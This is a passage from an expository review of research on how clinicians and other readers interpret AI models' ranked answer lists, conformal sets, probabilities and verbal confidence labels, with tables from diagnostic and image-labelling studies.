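The method also doesn't need the model's probabilities to be accurate. Models X and Y from earlier give identical lists, but the gap between the first two answers is 20 points for X and 82 for Y. At a 90% target, with 1 minus the probability as the score, both return all three answers to every question. A distortion that preserves the order of all the scores, across questions as well as within them, leaves every set unchanged. This makes conformal prediction robust to inflated confidence, but it also means that nobody can recover the probabilities from the sets.

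Printing sets for several targets would recover some of the lost information. Suppose that targets of 60%, 90% and 99% correspond to keeping answers with probabilities above 45%, 18% and 1.5%. The peaked distribution then gives sets of one, one and three answers, the intermediate one gives one, two and four, and the flat one gives none, four and four. In the peaked case, the reader could tell that the model's first probability is at least 45% and its second is below 18%, so the gap is more than 27 points. Adding more targets would narrow the possible range of each probability, until the sets amounted to a score printed beside each answer.

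## How readers take a ranked list

No published experiment appears to have shown people a ranked list without numbers and asked how probable they think each answer is, which would be the simplest way to learn what they infer from it. Studies of model advice mostly record which diagnosis or label people choose after seeing the advice, so they give only indirect evidence of how much more probable people think one answer is than the next.

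### Radiologists with a list of five

The closest test is in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each in free text, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation; another saw five diagnoses ranked from most to least likely, each with a short justification but no probability; and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

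| Format | Model's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was right. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it.)

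Only the gain with reasoning was clearly different from zero. The last column shows that radiologists who saw four alternatives accepted a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as those who saw a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

That interpretation is uncertain, because the model made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single answer and four when it gave reasoning. Radiologists might have made some of the list's mistakes anyway, but the study counts any matching diagnosis as following the model. Checking how often the unaided group gave the same wrong diagnoses would help to show whether radiologists followed the model or made the mistakes independently.

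The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, readers who saw a list scored 96%, those who saw reasoning scored 94%, and those who saw a single diagnosis scored 90%, and the format no longer had a significant effect. But scores this high suggest that the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a wrong list.

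Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. They base this on older research showing that people often overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. If they are right, readers of a ranked list assume that the correct answer is almost certainly on it, and a longer list strengthens that assumption. The experiment didn't test this directly.

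### Does the position itself matter?

Clinicians often choose the first diagnosis on an AI's list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, covers a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and its top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9%. About 72% of the diagnoses they took from the list were therefore ranked first. But they might have chosen many of the same diagnoses without seeing the list, because a good system puts the most likely diagnosis first.

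A survey of Italian physicians has the same problem. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (2026), physicians rated their agreement with three diagnoses that ChatGPT had suggested for one scenario. The average rating was 4.07 for the first, 1.82 for the second and 2.57 for the third. The first diagnosis was also the correct one, so its high rating may have nothing to do with its position. Physicians rated the third diagnosis higher than the second, so they were not simply following the order.

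To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to give different readers the same diagnoses in different orders, which nobody seems to have done. *First Impressions* (2026) tested a different kind of order by showing shoppers an AI summary either before or after other users' reviews. It reports that the summary influenced attitudes and purchase intentions more when people read it first, while the influence of the users' reviews didn't depend on the order. This suggests that it matters whether a clinician sees the list before forming an opinion, but not necessarily that readers give the first item extra weight because of its position.

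In an older trial, clinicians differed in how they used an AI's list of diagnoses. For *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues asked 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to read 16 case descriptions and write up to three diagnoses for each, most likely first. Half of the physicians also saw ten diagnoses from an AI system that predates today's language models. Most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case, while most of the more experienced doctors said they thought of their own diagnoses first.

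| Physician's diagnosis | On the AI's list, physician saw it | On the AI's list, physician didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Second | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Third | 61.7% | 43.1% |

The list had a larger effect on the physicians' alternatives than on their first choice. For half of the cases, the AI's ten diagnoses didn't include the right one, and 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list still matched something on it. Physicians without the list also gave many of these diagnoses. Harada and colleagues estimate the list's effect at about 15 percentage points, similar to the effect found in earlier studies of diagnostic software.

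A good list can help clinicians write a better one of their own. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025) tested AMIE, a diagnostic language model from Google. The share of clinicians' lists that got the top quality score, which meant the list included the right diagnosis, rose from 29% before they used AMIE to 49% afterwards. They also did better with AMIE than with internet search.

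Some doctors say they use lists mainly to check for gaps in their own thinking. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee described looking for diagnoses not yet considered: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." For someone who does read a list this way, its contents matter more than their order. But the interviews record what trainees believe they do, and the experiments suggest that people are more easily persuaded than this trainee claims to be.

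### When the advice is wrong

Taveekitworachai and colleagues base their case for ranked lists partly on *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). This trial randomized 457 hospital clinicians, who judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) each were to have caused a patient's breathing failure. A patient's breathing failure could have more than one cause.

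Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary model predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that led to a prediction reduced the drop to 9.1 points, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice harms diagnosis, but it did not compare a single answer with a list. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the AI gave predictions for each of the three conditions. One biased version always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, but its predictions for the other two conditions were normal. Clinicians saw the wrong prediction alongside normal predictions for two alternatives,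 and it still misled them. If anything, this is slight evidence that showing alternatives is not enough protection.

More recent work with language models has produced similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing the candidates greatly improved participants' accuracy when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong.

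*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning keeps physicians from being misled by its answer. The physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing the model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than the first or even worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't remove the effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they may have doubted them without knowing what to diagnose instead.

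In Spitzer and colleagues' results, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis less often with reasoning than with the list, but about as often with reasoning (30%) as with a single bare answer (25–31%). Only the comparison with the list therefore supports their view that reasoning helps physicians catch errors, which seems to conflict with the finding above.

### Probabilities on display

Two studies of image classifiers, both older than current language models, compared several ways of displaying the same model's output. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them certified dermatologists, diagnosed images of skin lesions as one of seven conditions, first alone and then with advice.

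Showing a probability for each of the seven conditions raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability that the lesion was malignant nor a set of similar images with known diagnoses raised accuracy. The probability of malignancy is little use for choosing among seven diagnoses, although it might help someone decide whether to take a biopsy.

The study also offers the best evidence that people respond to the size of the gap between two probabilities. When the AI disagreed with people's first diagnosis, they were more likely to switch if it gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They usually kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. But a large gap often goes with a low rank, and people who reconsider a diagnosis that the AI finds very unlikely may come to doubt it themselves. Tschandl and colleagues didn't test a display that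 showed only the order, so their study can't show how much the numbers added to the effect of the ranking.

People also trusted numbers that were wrong. When the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis came first, the median change in accuracy from AI support went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3. Experts were misled too. Showing the gap between probabilities therefore helps readers only if the model's probabilities are reliable.

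*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing lists with and without numbers. Its 600 participants, recruited online, each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no advice, a quarter saw the classifier's top label with its probability, a quarter saw its top ten labels with probabilities, and a quarter saw a conformal set in order of confidence but without numbers. Most of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the classifier less reliable.

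| Photographs | No advice | Top label with probability | Top ten with probabilities | Conformal set, no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Altered and hard, shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered and hard, longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the hard photographs, the conformal sets did better mainly because they contained the right label more often. They contained it 90% of the time in both rows, while the top ten contained it 60% of the time in the first row and 20% in the second. With the longest sets, people did no better than with no advice.

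The easy altered photographs are more useful for judging the effect of showing probabilities, because the top ten and the conformal sets always contained the right label. Accuracy was 85.7% with the top ten, which showed probabilities, and 79.5% with the conformal sets, which didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may have made the right label easier to find. But the margins of error overlap, and some of the sets were much longer than ten labels, which could explain the difference even if the probabilities had no effect.

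At the end, participants described how they had used the advice. Of the 35 who said they trusted the top-ten predictions, 54% placed more trust in those with high probabilities. Of the 26 who said they trusted the sets shown without probabilities, half focused on the labels at the top. Some readers therefore seem to treat position as a sign of confidence when they have no probabilities. This finding rests on only about 13 people, but it is the most direct evidence available on how people read a ranked list without numbers.

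No one seems to have repeated either comparison with a current language model. *Engaging with AI* (2025) supports the general idea that showing an AI's confidence helps people follow it when it is right and rely on it less when it is wrong. But its participants still tended to follow wrong suggestions.

### The confidence that readers assume

When a model gives no probability, people judge its confidence from its language. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how accurately people do this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

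| Model and questions | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

These models are all old now. Their probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

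In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step, and also when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that a long justification under one diagnosis in a ranked list could make it look more probable than the others, though the study tested only single answers.

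Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but the participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and people who can't judge the alternatives gain little from knowing that a first answer is doubtful. When participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

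### Words and tiers

These results make verbal labels look like a reasonable alternative to numbers, but readers may not agree on what each label means. People put the three phrases in the intended order, yet one reader might take "somewhat sure" to mean 50% and another 80%. Steyvers and colleagues point out that such phrases lack precision.

A fixed scale can reduce the ambiguity if readers know it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for at least 90%, "likely" for at least 66%, "about as likely as not" for 33–66%, "unlikely" for at most 33% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. Here is how it would label the three distributions used earlier:

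| Distribution | First answer | Other three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | Very likely | Very unlikely |
| Intermediate (0.50, 0.20, 0.17, 0.13) | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| Flat (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23) | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The labels distinguish all three cases, but they can leave the gap between answers vague. If the first answer is "about as likely as not" and the second is "unlikely", the gap could be anything from 0 to 66 percentage points. In the flat case, calling a 27% chance of a lung clot "unlikely" is correct on this scale, but a clinician might take it as a reason not to test for one.

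Tiers avoid that wording by grouping answers with similar probabilities. Suppose a new tier begins whenever an answer is less than half as likely as the one before it. The flat distribution then has all four answers in one tier, which shows the reader that none stands out. In the other two distributions, the first answer has its own tier and the other three share the next. The reader can tell that the first answer is more than twice as likely as the second, but not whether the gap is 30 or 91 percentage points.

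Of these displays, only numbers show the gap between answers directly, and they have the most supporting evidence from clinicians. Some evidence supports using words for single answers. No experiment seems to have tested how consistently people read tiers in a ranked list, or compared all three displays using the same probabilities. Until one does, a tier label with its numerical range beside it seems safer than the label alone, since the reader doesn't have to guess what the label means.

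### When the most dangerous diagnosis comes first

Everything so far assumes that the reader knows the list is in order of likelihood. Clinicians sometimes put the most dangerous diagnosis first instead, because it is the one they most need to rule out. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 60% chance of a strained muscle, a 15% chance of a heart attack and a 5% chance of a lung clot. A clinician ordering by danger might write heart attack, lung clot, strained muscle. A reader who took this as an order of likelihood would conclude that the chance of a strained muscle is at most one in three, because two other diagnoses would have to be at least as likely.

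Readers can also mistake a list ordered by probability for one ordered by danger. A clinician who is used to seeing dangerous conditions first might read "pulmonary embolism" at the top of a model's list as a reminder to exclude a clot, even when the model gives it a probability of 94%. The same clinician might assume that the last diagnosis is harmless when it is only improbable.

Some proposed uses of lists largely ignore the order. *ChatGPT-5 vs oral medicine experts for rank-based differential diagnosis of oral lesions* treats the top three or five diagnoses as a safety margin against missing a cancer. According to the paper, current guidelines usually call for an urgent biopsy or referral if a malignant lesion is among ChatGPT-5's top three. Referral guidelines are unlikely to name a particular chatbot, but the rule is sensible when missing a cancer is the main worry. Under this rule,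 a cancer ranked third leads to the same action as one ranked first, whether its probability is 30% or 3%.

No experiment seems to have tested whether clinicians reading a model's list confuse order of likelihood with order of danger. The confusion would be easy to prevent with a heading such as "most likely first" and a separate mark beside any diagnosis that is dangerous to miss. A lung clot with a 5% probability could then stay near the bottom of the list and still get the clinician's attention.
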